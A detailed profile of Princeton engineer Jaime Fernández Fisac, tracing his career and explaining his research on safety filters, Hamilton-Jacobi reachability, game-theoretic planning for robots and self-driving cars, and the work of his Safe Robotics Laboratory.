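# Jaime Fernández Fisac: Career and Research in Robot and AI Safety

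## Who is Jaime Fernández Fisac, and how did he come to work on robot safety?

Jaime Fernández Fisac is an engineer who studies how to keep robots, and more recently other AI systems, from harming people. He is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at Princeton University, where he runs the Safe Robotics Laboratory. His best-known work combines two fields. Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, can prove that a machine will stay out of danger, but in practice only when the machine is fairly simple. Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a score, works on complicated machines but provides no such proof. Fisac writes on his page on the laboratory's website that he wants such systems to "reason robustly about their own safety despite using inevitably flawed models". His concern with flawed models goes back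 to his doctoral work at the University of California, Berkeley.

### Education and advisers

Fisac earned a combined bachelor's and master's degree in electrical engineering from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid in 2012 and a master's in aeronautics from Cranfield University in England in 2013. These dates come from the biography accompanying Nash (2019), *Safe Robot Learning on Hardware with Jaime Fernández Fisac*, a podcast interview for the robotics site Robohub. He then moved to Berkeley for a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences, with a fellowship from Spain's La Caixa Foundation.

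Sources disagree about when he finished his doctorate. *Jaime Fernandez Fisac*, a profile by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), lists him as a PhD student from 2013 to 2018. But Nash's interview of February 2019 introduces him as a final-year candidate, and a Princeton University notice (2019) for his talk there on 26 February also describes him as still working towards the doctorate. The author biography in *FaSTrack* (2021), a paper he co-wrote on planning a robot's path quickly and following it safely, dates the doctorate to 2019, which is consistent with the interview and the notice. He spent the following year at the self-driving car company Waymo and joined Princeton in 2020.

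Nash and CHAI also differ on who supervised him. Nash names the professors Shankar Sastry, Claire Tomlin and Anca Dragan, while CHAI names Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. The accounts are compatible because CHAI is describing the guidance he had on one project, about robots that infer what people want. His papers' author lists support this. Tomlin co-wrote the work on computing safe behaviour, Sastry and Dragan co-wrote the work on driving, and Griffiths joined Sastry and Dragan on the project CHAI describes.

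Fisac explained why he works on safety in a talk he gave as a candidate for a faculty post at Carnegie Mellon University, which published a summary. Engineers had traditionally analysed safety in advance, for controlled places such as a cage on a factory floor. Homes, cities and roads are far more varied, and a guarantee worked out beforehand may no longer hold once one of its assumptions turns out to be false. He wanted robots to allow for differences between their models and the world while they were running.

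### Safe sets and the braking example

A robot is moving at 10 m/s towards a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, which is 100/10, or 10 m. If the robot is 8 m from the wall, it hasn't crashed yet, but nothing it does can prevent the crash.

The *failure set* contains the states a system must never enter, here those in which the robot has hit the wall. A state includes speed as well as position. The *safe set* contains the states from which some strategy can keep the system out of the failure set permanently. At 10 m/s the safe set begins 10 m from the wall, so the robot at 8 m is outside both sets and can no longer avoid the wall, although a check for collisions would not detect a problem yet.

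A *safety filter* is a monitor that overrides a controller only when an action would take the system out of the safe set. With 30 m to spare, the filter does not override the robot's ordinary controller, but at 10 m it brakes as hard as it can. Full braking is the *fallback policy* in this example, the strategy the filter switches to when it must prevent a failure.

If the wall were instead an obstacle that could advance 2 m while the robot brakes, the robot would need 12 m to be sure of stopping in time. The obstacle may stay put, but the designer cannot count on that. Control theorists therefore treat safety as a *zero-sum game*, a model of two players in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The system tries to stay safe, and an imagined adversary tries to make it fail. A strategy that works against the worst the adversary can do also works against anything milder, provided that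 the model correctly describes what the adversary can do.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the safe set by solving such a game. Its *safety value function* gives, for each state, the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if both players play their best. The braking robot's margin is its distance from the obstacle. At 15 m, the value is 5 m against the wall and 3 m against the advancing obstacle; at 8 m, the values are −2 m and −4 m. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable, and zero marks the edge of the safe set.

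With time cut into steps and the adversary left out, the function obeys a short rule, given here as in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026):

V(s) = min { h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here h(s) is the margin in the present state s, and f(s, a) is the state that follows if the system takes action a. Under this rule, the worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst one still to come after the best available action, whichever is worse. Including the adversary adds a minimum over its moves inside the maximum.

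The classical way to solve this is to lay a grid over all possible states and apply the rule repeatedly until the results stop changing. The braking robot's state has two numbers, distance and speed, so 100 values of each make 10,000 grid points. A six-number state needs a trillion points at the same resolution. This growth, known as the curse of dimensionality, hindered nearly everything Fisac tried at Berkeley.

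### Learning to fly without crashing

A robot that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and some can stop it from learning any further. Researchers had relied on improvised protection, such as a pilot ready to take over a learning helicopter, an empty track for a car practising power slides, or a net around an aerobatic drone. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), instead added a safety filter to the learning system. The paper consolidated earlier work, including a 2014 conference paper, so Fisac was working on the subject within about a year of leaving Cranfield.

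Their method starts from a rough model of the drone's motion and adds an unknown force, the disturbance, to represent everything the model leaves out. In the game, the adversary controls this force within limits. The learning controller acts freely while the safety value function is positive, and the fallback policy takes over when the function reaches zero. The filter works with any learning algorithm because it needs no access to the algorithm's workings.

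The limits on the force are difficult to set. Wide limits shrink the safe set until the drone can hardly explore, while limits that are too narrow leave out forces that really occur, so the guarantee no longer holds. Fisac and colleagues set the limits from flight data. They compared the drone's measured motion with the model's prediction using a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that estimates an unknown function and its uncertainty at each point. A computer uses the result to recalculate the limits and then the safe set. Between recalculations, the filter tracks the probability that the real force is still within the limits. If this probability falls below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over, even when the drone is well inside the safe set.

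They also proved that the limits don't have to be correct everywhere. States with equal safety value form contours around the failure set. If the limits are correct along just one contour between the drone and the edge of the safe set, the fallback policy can keep the drone from crossing that contour. Checking this in flight was impractical because the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at once. In the experiments, the filter therefore checked the limits only at the drone's current state, which gives a weaker, local guarantee.

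The first experiment began with a drone in mid-air and every weight in its learning controller set to zero, so it fell. Near the floor, the filter commanded full thrust and caught it. The two controllers then alternated close to the ground for some time, which slowed the learning because data from an overridden flight provide little information about the controller being trained. After about 40 seconds the learned controller could climb by itself, and after 60 it was roughly following its target path. In the second experiment, the drone computed a new safe set from only 10 seconds of data. The set was too large, but the confidence check kept the drone away from the floor until better data arrived. For the last experiment, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. The drone backed away from the disturbed air when the check was running, but hit the ground repeatedly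 when it was not.

The fan test is good evidence for the confidence check in particular, because the same drone flew the same task with and without the check. But the problem was very small. The state consisted of altitude and vertical speed, a separate controller kept the drone level, and a motion-capture system supplied its position. Fisac and colleagues acknowledged that both the Hamilton-Jacobi computation and the Gaussian process scale poorly. They pointed to methods that break a large system into loosely connected smaller ones, but these help only when the system can be split that way.

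### Predicting people and learning from them

People are harder to model than air. A robot can predict where someone will walk by assuming they are heading for a known destination, but the prediction fails when they step around spilled coffee that the robot has not detected. The robot could instead treat the person as the adversary in a zero-sum game, but guarding against everything the person could do would leave it little room to move.

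Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, looked for something in between. They began with a standard formula in which the probability of an action grows with exp(βQ), where Q measures how well the action serves the person's presumed goal. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and when it is large, the person almost always takes the best one. Other researchers had interpreted β as the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treated it as how confident the robot should be in its model. For example, someone who walks around a spill is behaving sensibly, but the robot's model may not include the spill. After each observed step, the robot updates its estimate of β by Bayes' rule, using about ten candidate values to keep the calculation fast. As β falls, the predicted positions spread out and the robot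 gives the person more room.

For the robot's own motion, they used the first version of FaSTrack, which computes in advance how far a drone can stray from its planned path. Combining the two gave a probability of collision, and the planner rejected any point on a path where that probability exceeded 1%.

The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive method with fixed high confidence (β = 10) and fixed low confidence (β = 0.05). When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When the spill was in the way, the adaptive drone kept a greater distance and still arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, the distances were similar and the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. The researchers also flew a small real drone around a person as a demonstration.

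The planner's safety certificate can understate the risk of a path. To save time, the planner treats the risk at the path's most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole path. If three moments carry a 1% risk each, the true total could approach 3%, but the planner would still count 1%. Fisac and colleagues accepted that this estimate is optimistic and relied on constant replanning to correct it. They also assumed one person who never reacts to the robot, an assumption that replayed recordings cannot test. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, a 2021 follow-up from Dragan's group, addressed such reactions three years later. In it, the robot also infers how closely a person's behavior matches the predictions of a game-theoretic model of the encounter.

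Sometimes a robot needs to work out what a person wants. This is a small version of the value-alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's objectives match those of its users. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already modeled this as a game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a robot share one objective that only the human knows. Their solution assumed that the human was perfectly rational and had agreed on a strategy with the robot beforehand. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) instead used a model of human behavior from cognitive science. In this model the human makes mistakes but is "pedagogic", choosing actions partly for what they will teach the robot. The robot is "pragmatic", meaning that it interprets each action as coming from someone who is trying to be understood.

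In their example, a human and a robot cook together. The human wants soup, but the robot starts out expecting salad. The human waits on the second turn. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach then, so the pragmatic robot infers that the human wants soup and helps make it. A robot that interprets actions literally, as if the human assumed the goal was already known, doesn't make this inference. With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable simulated human, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time under the new model and 46% under the standard one. With a very erratic human, the figures were 29% and 24%.

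These numbers show how much mutual understanding helps when it exists, but they don't show whether real cooks behave this way, because the simulated human followed exactly the model that the robot assumed. Fisac and colleagues raised two further difficulties. First, several conventions can be equally consistent. A red button might mean "fetch the red object" or, by an odd but workable agreement, "fetch the blue object." Second, computing the solution remains intractable in general. The project still influenced his thinking. According to CHAI, he came to think that the safer robots will be those that win people's cooperation, and he hoped that designing them would yield insights into the long-term safety of AI.

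### Driving as a game

On the road, each driver's best move depends on the other's. Most planning software predicted where other cars would go and then steered around them as if their paths were fixed, which makes a car overly cautious and sometimes unsafe. Some newer planners were built on the opposite assumption, that the human driver would foresee the robot car's path and make way for it. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) accounts for how each driver influences the other. The game is no longer zero-sum, since each driver has their own goals and neither wants a crash.

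Solving the full game was too slow, so they split it between two planners. The strategic planner covers 5 seconds but describes the two cars with only three or four numbers, such as the gap between them and their relative speed. It works backwards from the end of those 5 seconds to calculate a value for every state. The tactical planner uses a detailed model of the car to plan just half a second ahead, and adds the strategic value of the state in which that plan would end, to include the plan's later consequences.

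In simulated highway driving, the tactical planner alone completed an easy merge, but slowly. In a harder merge, where it started behind the other car, it got past but failed to change lane. When it had to overtake a car in its own lane, it accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. The combined planner completed all three manoeuvres. To test whether the combined planner did better only because it looked further ahead, the researchers extended the tactical planner to 2 seconds and started it from several trajectories, but it still failed to overtake. They concluded that its assumption about the other driver caused the failure. When they restored a calculation from an earlier planner that treats the human as adapting to the car's plan, the car cut in too early during the hard merge and collided.

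"Success" here meant getting in front, because the objective rewarded the car for being ahead. In one run it reached 39.94 m/s, almost 5 m/s above its target speed. A more detailed version of the strategic planner first drove up close behind the other car to press it to change lanes, a tactic Fisac and colleagues called "tailgating". They argued that a planner is only as aggressive as the objective its designers write. That is fair, but deciding what objective to write is still hard. The human drivers were also simulated, and the team computed the strategic values in advance for one straight road.

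The larger restriction was the limit of two vehicles, because the computation grows exponentially with each one added. Researchers were still working on this problem seven years later. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, described pairwise games as the most popular approach in the literature and proposed including only a limited number of nearby road users as players.

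### From exact computation to reinforcement learning

The last of the main Berkeley papers addressed the amount of computation needed to find safe sets. Neural networks trained with reinforcement learning (RL) could already find good, if approximate, strategies for systems far too large for a grid. But standard RL adds up rewards over time, which is a poor way to measure safety, because a robot that keeps a wide margin for 99 steps and crashes on the hundredth still gets a high total.

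One could train a network on the rule for the safety value function given above, but the rule has a mathematical defect. It does not reliably pull a wrong guess towards the right answer. If the smallest margin anywhere is −2, for instance, then the guess that every state has value −5 satisfies the rule perfectly, and repeated updates will never correct it. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, overcame this with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, an idea that they had introduced shortly before and now carried over to RL. Without the adversary, the new rule is:

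V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min { h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

It is as if the game had a small chance of ending at every step, with the current margin as the final score. Each update now shrinks the gap between any two guesses by at least the factor γ, so they converge on a single answer. Common RL algorithms depend on this property, called contraction.

The discounted value can never be lower than the true one, so any error makes a state look safer than it is. For example, a state with a margin of 8 m may lead inevitably to one with a permanent value of −2 m. With γ = 0.5, the first state's value is 3 m, which looks safe. With γ = 0.99, it is −1.9 m, close to the true value of −2 m. Moving γ closer to 1 reduces the error but slows convergence.

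Fisac and colleagues checked the method on problems with known exact or numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. For an 18-dimensional system, a grid with only ten values per dimension would need 10¹⁸ points. The method is probably his most influential result from Berkeley. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the 2019 paper with the discount factor that makes this kind of learning possible, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* credits it with extending Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to high-dimensional systems.

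The method no longer provided the proof. A grid computation has known error bounds, but a neural network may be badly wrong about states that were rare in its training, and a filter that relies on it will then fail to intervene. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, including Fisac and Tomlin, responded in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by treating the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle", whose suggestions a separate supervisor has to check before the robot acts on them.

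## What did he do at Waymo, and what has he built at Princeton?

Fisac worked at Waymo between the 2019 paper on reinforcement learning and the 2021 paper on checking learned policies, but little about that time is public. CHAI lists him as a research scientist there. According to the staff page of his Safe Robotics Laboratory, *The Safe Robotics Lab team*, he worked on safety and interaction for autonomous vehicles and joined Princeton in August 2020. Neither source gives a starting date at Waymo. He was still a doctoral candidate in late February 2019, so if he finished the doctorate first, he spent less than eighteen months at the company. *Safety and Interaction* (2019), his invited talk at a workshop on machine learning for driving, was subtitled "the Game Theory of Autonomous Vehicles", which suggests that he was still working on the problem he had studied at Berkeley.

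Fisac writes in his biography that at Waymo he pioneered approaches to interaction planning, meaning how a car should move when the people around it will react, and that these "continue to shape how autonomous vehicles share the road today". The workshop's speaker page reprints this biography, so it isn't independent confirmation. No Waymo paper or patent in his name is easy to find, and neither is a company statement about his work, so what he contributed and whether today's cars use it rest on his word. This doesn't refute the claim, since companies seldom reveal whose ideas their cars use. Waymo was interested in the subject. In August 2019, when his former adviser Anca Dragan was a research scientist there, the company published *Why Some Give and Take Could Help Self-Driving Cars Negotiate*, a post about her work.

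### The Safe Robotics Laboratory

Fisac's Safe Robotics Laboratory began when he arrived at Princeton. The lab holds that safety "means more than a low probability of failure". The people responsible for a robot should know that it will foresee hazards and avoid them. Haimin Hu, one of the lab's doctoral graduates, explained the difficulty in Robohub's *Interview with Haimin Hu* (2025). If a self-driving car avoids hitting a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, it is hard to say whether that is enough, and harder still if the car manages it only by always stopping until the cyclist moves away. Hu wants to supplement such statistics with firm guarantees that hold under a vetted set of operating conditions, as engineers provide for bridges and elevators. The robot should then learn about the people near it while it is running, so that its caution slows it down less.

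The laboratory has two commercial walking robots, the two-legged Digit from Agility Robotics and the four-legged Spirit from Ghost Robotics. Its members also built a small truck for one of Princeton's engineering courses.

Three students have completed doctorates under Fisac. The staff page still lists them as students, but the laboratory's news page records their defences. Kai-Chieh Hsu, the first author of the 2021 paper, started at Princeton a year before Fisac and joined his laboratory in autumn 2020. He defended his thesis, *Scaling Full-Stack Safety for Learning-Enabled Robot Autonomy*, in May 2024. "Full-stack" refers to the whole chain of software in a robot, from predicting what others will do to controlling the motors. Hsu aimed to make safety methods work on complicated machines, and to connect the parts of that chain so that the robot is no more cautious than necessary. He joined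 the self-driving company Nuro as a research scientist in July 2024.

Hu defended *Game-Theoretic Integration of Safety and Learning for Human-Centered Robotics* in August 2025. His central idea is that a robot's plans should account for what it knows as well as where things are. For example, a car may be unsure whether the driver alongside wants to merge, and some of its possible moves will prompt a response that shows the driver's intention. A planner that uses only positions and speeds doesn't count that information as a benefit. By the time of the interview, Hu had accepted a faculty post in computer science at Johns Hopkins University. In August 2026, the profile *Haimin Hu* from xLAB, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, still described him as an incoming professor at Johns Hopkins and a postdoctoral researcher at xLAB.

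Zixu Zhang defended his thesis in April 2026. The laboratory's announcement doesn't include the thesis title or his next position. On an older personal page, Zhang wrote that he was interested in how robots perceive and act, especially when their perception is limited.

Three more doctoral students joined between 2021 and 2022. Duy Phuong Nguyen works on robots that adapt safely to unfamiliar situations, Madison Bland on underwater robots for environmental monitoring, and Kaiqu Liang on robots that use language. Several of the laboratory's undergraduates and master's students have gone on to doctorates elsewhere, including Ken Nakamura at Carnegie Mellon and Jovana Kondic and Anoop Sonar at MIT. Promise Ekpo, who went on to Cornell, wrote her master's thesis on how persuasive behaviour emerges in AI agents built on language models, an early sign of the laboratory's interest in AI systems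 other than robots.

### Collaborators

Most of Fisac's collaborations concern robots that share a space with people or other robots. His longest-running collaboration is with Andrea Bajcsy, now at Carnegie Mellon, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on drones flying near pedestrians. The drone in that paper planned without accounting for what it would later learn about the pedestrian. Bajcsy and the Princeton group addressed that problem in *Deception Game*, which Hu, Zhang and Nakamura presented in November 2023. *Deception Game* includes the robot's future learning in the safety calculation.

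Naomi Leonard, a Princeton professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering, brought a different kind of mathematics from her research on how groups such as honeybee swarms and bird flocks reach decisions quickly. In her models, each member's "opinion" is a number for how strongly it leans towards an option, and equations describe how the members' opinions influence one another. Such models help break deadlocks, such as when two people in a corridor keep stepping to the same side. In December 2023, Hsu and Nakamura presented a paper with her that derives the equations from a game between the agents. In 2025, Hu presented one in which a neural network learns the equations.

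Leonard and Fisac also applied these models to motor racing, with support from the Toyota Research Institute. According to Princeton Engineering's *Data drives quicker, safer decisions for race cars and robots* (2024), they planned to train neural networks on data from real and simulated races and use them to tune the opinion models so that a car never hesitates for long between two moves. They also wanted the car's AI to infer the driver's changing priorities and to warn the driver or intervene without causing alarm. Fisac said racing suited the project because drivers push the car to its limits and "a single misstep can have catastrophic consequences". The partnership later ran a study with 83 people in a racing simulator to find out whether a safety filter could protect drivers without making them feel they had lost control. D'Oleire Uquillas describes the study in *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't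 Drive You Off the Track*.

Fisac and Bartolomeo Stellato share an interest in computing speed. Stellato works on optimisation, and Princeton Engineering's *Four from Engineering win Sloan Fellowships* (2026) says he specialises in algorithms for decisions that must be fast and reliable. Since autumn 2022 his group and Fisac's have shared a postdoctoral researcher, the mathematician Gabriele Dragotto. Dragotto and Hu led *Who Plays First?*, a 2024 paper on Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond in turn. If several robots must cross the same space, the order in which they commit affects how long everyone takes. Ten robots can commit in more than 3.6 million orders, so a planner cannot simply try them all. A related problem had limited Fisac's highway planner to two cars.

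Peter Ramadge's group at Princeton worked with Hsu and Fisac on control barrier functions. These limit how quickly a system may approach the edge of the safe set, so a filter built on them corrects the system gradually instead of at the last moment. Engineers usually have to design these functions by hand for each system. The joint paper, *Fast, Smooth, and Safe* (2023), shows how to construct one while the robot is running.

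The laboratory's work with NVIDIA grew out of Hsu's 2022 internship there. It produced a 2023 paper on predicting where vehicles will go, using a measure of how much responsibility each road user takes for safety. In 2026, Princeton University's list of Fisac's recent publications included work on a traffic simulator, a chapter with Somil Bansal on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning in safe control, and work with the engineer Glaucio Paulino on modular origami robots that fold themselves. It also included a paper on training language models co-written with Tom Griffiths, who had worked with Fisac on the cooking robot at Berkeley.

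The project on gas leaks is the furthest from his main subject. Gerard Wysocki, a Princeton electrical engineer, leads it, and the other members are Fisac and the environmental engineers Mark Zondlo and Elie Bou-Zeid. Princeton Engineering's *Drone-assisted laser scanners pinpoint gas leaks from the air* (2024) explains that most monitoring systems stand on the ground and detect one or a few chemicals. The team's system combines drones and lasers with mathematical models of how gases spread through the atmosphere. It can detect dozens of chemicals at once and map their plumes in three dimensions, which helps operators trace each gas to its source. It could find methane leaks at fracking sites or toxic fumes after a disaster. The announcement does not specify who did what, but given his background, Fisac probably worked on the drones. The team has partnered with the optical equipment company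 ThorLabs to sell the system as ChemScanAir.

### Rank, awards and grants

In August 2026, the engineering school's page on Fisac still listed him as an assistant professor. Besides his post in electrical and computer engineering, he is a core faculty member of Princeton Robotics and an associated member of the computer science department. He is also affiliated with Princeton's AI Lab and with the university's research centres for technology policy and for statistics and machine learning.

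His largest publicly documented grant is a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for *Towards a Game Theory of Safe Human-Centered Robotics*, a project running from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2029. CAREER awards support early-career researchers who show promise in both research and teaching, and are worth at least $400,000 over five years, according to Princeton Engineering's *Three engineering faculty members receive NSF CAREER awards*.

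Sony gave him a Focused Research Award in September 2023 for work on safe navigation of mobile robots. He also holds a Google award, which one version of his biography calls a faculty research award and another calls the Google Research Scholar Award. Neither version gives the award's date or purpose.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for work on humanity's long-term survival, has also supported the laboratory. In November 2023 the laboratory thanked the fund for supporting its "continuing collaboration" with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that provides practical help to university researchers. The announcement does not include the amount. Sony and the NSF are paying for robotics, whereas the laboratory said this support was meant to make AI technology safer and more beneficial to humanity.

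It is unclear whether he has won a junior faculty award from Princeton's engineering school. He is not among the six 2021 winners named in Princeton Engineering's *Junior faculty awards recognize excellence in research and teaching*, or on the 2023 list. The school's page on him links to an apparently recent story about these awards, so he may have won later.

### Vault Robotics

In 2023 Fisac co-founded Vault Robotics with Robert Shi, a former master's student in the laboratory. Shi had worked there on actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints, and on driving many joints more efficiently. Shi became chief executive and Fisac chief technical consultant. The company aims to automate a package's trip from the van to the customer's door, which Viodi's *The Start of a Journey to Deliver the Last 50 Feet* calls the hardest part of its journey.

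The proposed robot has both legs and wheels. It would hop out of the van, roll along flat ground, climb kerbs and steps, leave the package and return. It would therefore travel a much shorter distance than delivery robots that cross whole neighbourhoods on the pavement. A person would stay with the van to supervise several robots and step in if one had trouble. The safety software, which draws on Fisac's research, would keep each robot inside its safe set and produce safety records that a regulator could read.

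Princeton's Keller Center describes an invention that matches this one, without naming Vault or Fisac. It calls the design patent-pending and projects that a van could make up to twice as many deliveries per hour, because several robots would walk to different doors at once. It also projects that the industry would save $10 billion a year, or about $1.40 for each of the 7 billion household packages the center expects annually in the United States by 2030. These projections come from people promoting an invention, and they depend on a robot that can handle ordinary doorsteps reliably with little help.

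In June 2024, when Viodi interviewed the founders, the company was still trying to turn its animations into a working product. It was working with the Urban Robotics Foundation, which was drafting an international standard for robots in public spaces, and with Catena, a consortium that wants to automate delivery from warehouse to doorstep. News of a product, a customer or a street trial since then is hard to find. Craft.co's business directory entry, *Vault Robotics*, lists the company as active, but such entries can stay up after a company closes.

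### Teaching at AI4ALL

Fisac also helps to run Princeton's AI4ALL, a free summer camp on AI for high school students. The computer scientist Olga Russakovsky co-founded AI4ALL at Stanford in 2015 because she worried that most people in the field came from similar backgrounds, and she later brought the programme to Princeton. Princeton Computer Science's *AI4All summer program featured on NBC Today show* (2023) lists her, Fisac and Ed Felten as co-directors. That year's 30 students worked in four teams, including a robotics team that used simulations to study how groups of robots of very different sizes could find targets such as forest fires, volcanic activity or mutated blood cells.

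The three-week camp in 2025 took 30 students from low-income families. Gaines (2025), in *A summer camp aims to close the AI know-how gap*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, described Fisac teaching a class there on how AI can help drones fly. Students asked how a mathematical model could account for everything that might affect a flight, including weather and human behaviour. "Our models of the robot are always going to be wrong," he replied, according to WBHM's *An AI divide is growing in schools*, a longer version of the report. He said the remedy was to let the drone correct itself slightly with each decision.

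## How do his lab's safety filters work, and what have they achieved?

In a 2022 Princeton Engineering profile, *To guarantee safety, these robots dance the bolero*, Fisac said that a gap between a model and the world will remain no matter how carefully engineers design the model or how much data they train it on, and that the gap will appear "at the least convenient time". A robot therefore has to reason about how its predictions could fail, and avoid situations it could not get out of if they did. His laboratory builds this into its safety filters by training them against an adversary that exploits this gap.

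### Training against an adversary

Engineers can compute a safe set exactly for systems with five or six state variables. A flying drone needs 12, and a walking robot 30 to 50. Fisac's 2019 work at Berkeley had shown that a neural network could approximate the safety value function for larger systems. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, applied this to the two-player game by training three networks together. The controller tries to keep the robot safe. The adversary chooses disturbances, such as pushes, within limits that the designers set. The critic estimates the safety value function. Training repeats four steps:

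1. A simulator plays the controller against the adversary and records each state, both players' moves and the safety margin that results.
2. The training program corrects the critic's estimates, using a two-player version of the discounted rule from 2019.
3. It adjusts the controller to raise the critic's estimate and the adversary to lower it.
4. It ranks saved versions of both players by playing them against one another, so that neither learns to beat only its latest opponent.

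Hsu and colleagues treat the learned fallback policy as untrusted, as in the 2021 paper on checking learned policies. Each time the robot's ordinary software proposes an action, a computer simulates that action followed by the fallback policy. It then computes a region around the simulated path that contains everywhere the permitted disturbances could take the robot. If the region is free of failures, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it continues with the last fallback that passed the check.

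This check holds even if the critic is badly wrong, as long as the model and the disturbance limits are right. But allowing for every disturbance at once makes the filter cautious. It stepped in about five times as often as an exact filter would have.

### The gameplay filter

Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, gave up that guarantee for a filter that interferes less and works on a four-legged robot. Earlier filters for legged robots used simplified models of motion, which become inaccurate when a push knocks the robot out of its normal gait. The gameplay filter uses a full model with 36 state variables. During training, the adversary could push the robot anywhere on its body, in any direction, with up to 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 5 kg. The failure set contained every state in which any part of the robot other than a foot touched the ground.

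On the real robot, a computer simulates a short match about 3.5 times a second. The simulated robot takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy for up to three seconds while the learned adversary pushes it. It wins if it reaches a low, stable stance without falling first. If it wins, the ordinary controller stays in charge, and if it loses, the fallback policy takes over.

The stable stance matters because a robot can be upright at the end of a match and still be about to fall. In short simulated matches, a filter that checked only for falls did worse than no filter. With the version that required a stable stance, the robot never fell at any match length, although the filter intervened more often when matches were shorter.

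Using the critic to judge whether an action is safe would be quicker, but it is hard to know when the critic is wrong. A simulated match uses the robot's actual fallback policy and a physics engine, so the main unknown is how good the adversary is. A fall shows that permitted pushes can defeat the fallback, at least in the simulator. Staying upright is weaker evidence of safety, because a better adversary might have made the robot fall.

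The researchers tested the filter on a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 robot. They pulled the robot with a rope as it walked, then sent it over a slope and foam mounds that the training had not included.

| Control of the S40 | Pulling runs without a fall | Pulls withstood | Rough-ground runs without a fall | Average time over rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 | 41.2 s |
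| Filter using the critic alone | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 33.5 s |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 | 16.4 s |

All three falls with the gameplay filter came at pulls above the 50 N limit, and the weakest pull that caused a fall peaked at 52.7 N. On rough ground, successful crossings took two and a half times as long with the filter as without it. On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 runs, but the manufacturer's own walking controller did so in 7. The researchers caution against fine comparisons because they pulled the rope by hand, so the forces varied from run to run.

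In a harder test, run in simulation, the researchers trained a new adversary to find the weaknesses of each control scheme, then played 1,000 matches. The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84 to 89% of matches against random pushes, but in only 3% against the adversary trained to beat it. Some starting states may have been impossible to defend, but the filter survived 35 to 45% of the same starts against adversaries trained on other controllers. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to handle the worst case, and testing with random pushes would have missed it. Nguyen and colleagues write that their approach is "not a method that should be placed in sole charge" where a failure would be unacceptable.

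Part of the trouble was that training wasn't guaranteed to produce a good adversary. *MAGICS* (2024), by Wang, Hu, Nguyen and Fisac, improved the training by making the critic's updates account for how the two players will respond, whereas ISAACS updates each network separately. MAGICS provably converges to a local solution, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy slightly, though a very different strategy might still do better. In a hardware test, a Go2 trained with MAGICS stayed upright for all 25 seconds under pulls that peaked above 120 N, and did better than one trained with ISAACS.

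### Caution around people

Nguyen and colleagues answer the common objection that worst-case design makes robots too timid to be useful by defining "worst case" as the worst of the conditions that the designers chose to cover. Engineers, for example, certify an elevator for every load up to 300 kg, rather than for 95% of those loads. If a robot guards against a condition that nobody cares about, its designers should take that condition off the list.

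This works well for loads and pushes but is harder to apply to people. The designers of a self-driving car can't assume that nobody will ever dash across the road, yet a car that expects everyone to do so will make little progress.

In *Deception Game* (2023), Hu, Zhang and colleagues traced much of this caution to the usual assumption that the robot will learn nothing more about the person during the encounter. In their example, a car doesn't know whether the person crossing ahead is walking, at up to 2 m/s, or riding a Segway, at up to 8 m/s. A conventional filter guards against both possibilities throughout, even though the car will soon see how the person moves.

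They therefore added the robot's beliefs to its state. In the new game, the adversary chooses the person's movements, and each movement changes both the person's position and the robot's beliefs. The analysis leaves out movements that only one type of person could make while the robot considers that type less than 20% likely. It restores them once the probability reaches 20%, and it accounts in advance for the chance that this will happen. The adversary's best tactic is often to move ambiguously for as long as it can, which gives the method its name.

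The safety proof assumes that the person never makes a movement the analysis is currently leaving out, which Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. They tested the new policy in 1,000 simulated crossings, using a problem small enough to solve on a grid. When the hypothesis held, the policy never failed and took an average of 4.73 seconds. A policy that guarded against both types throughout was just as safe but took 6.27 seconds. One that acted on its best guess took 4.49 seconds but failed in 11% of trials.

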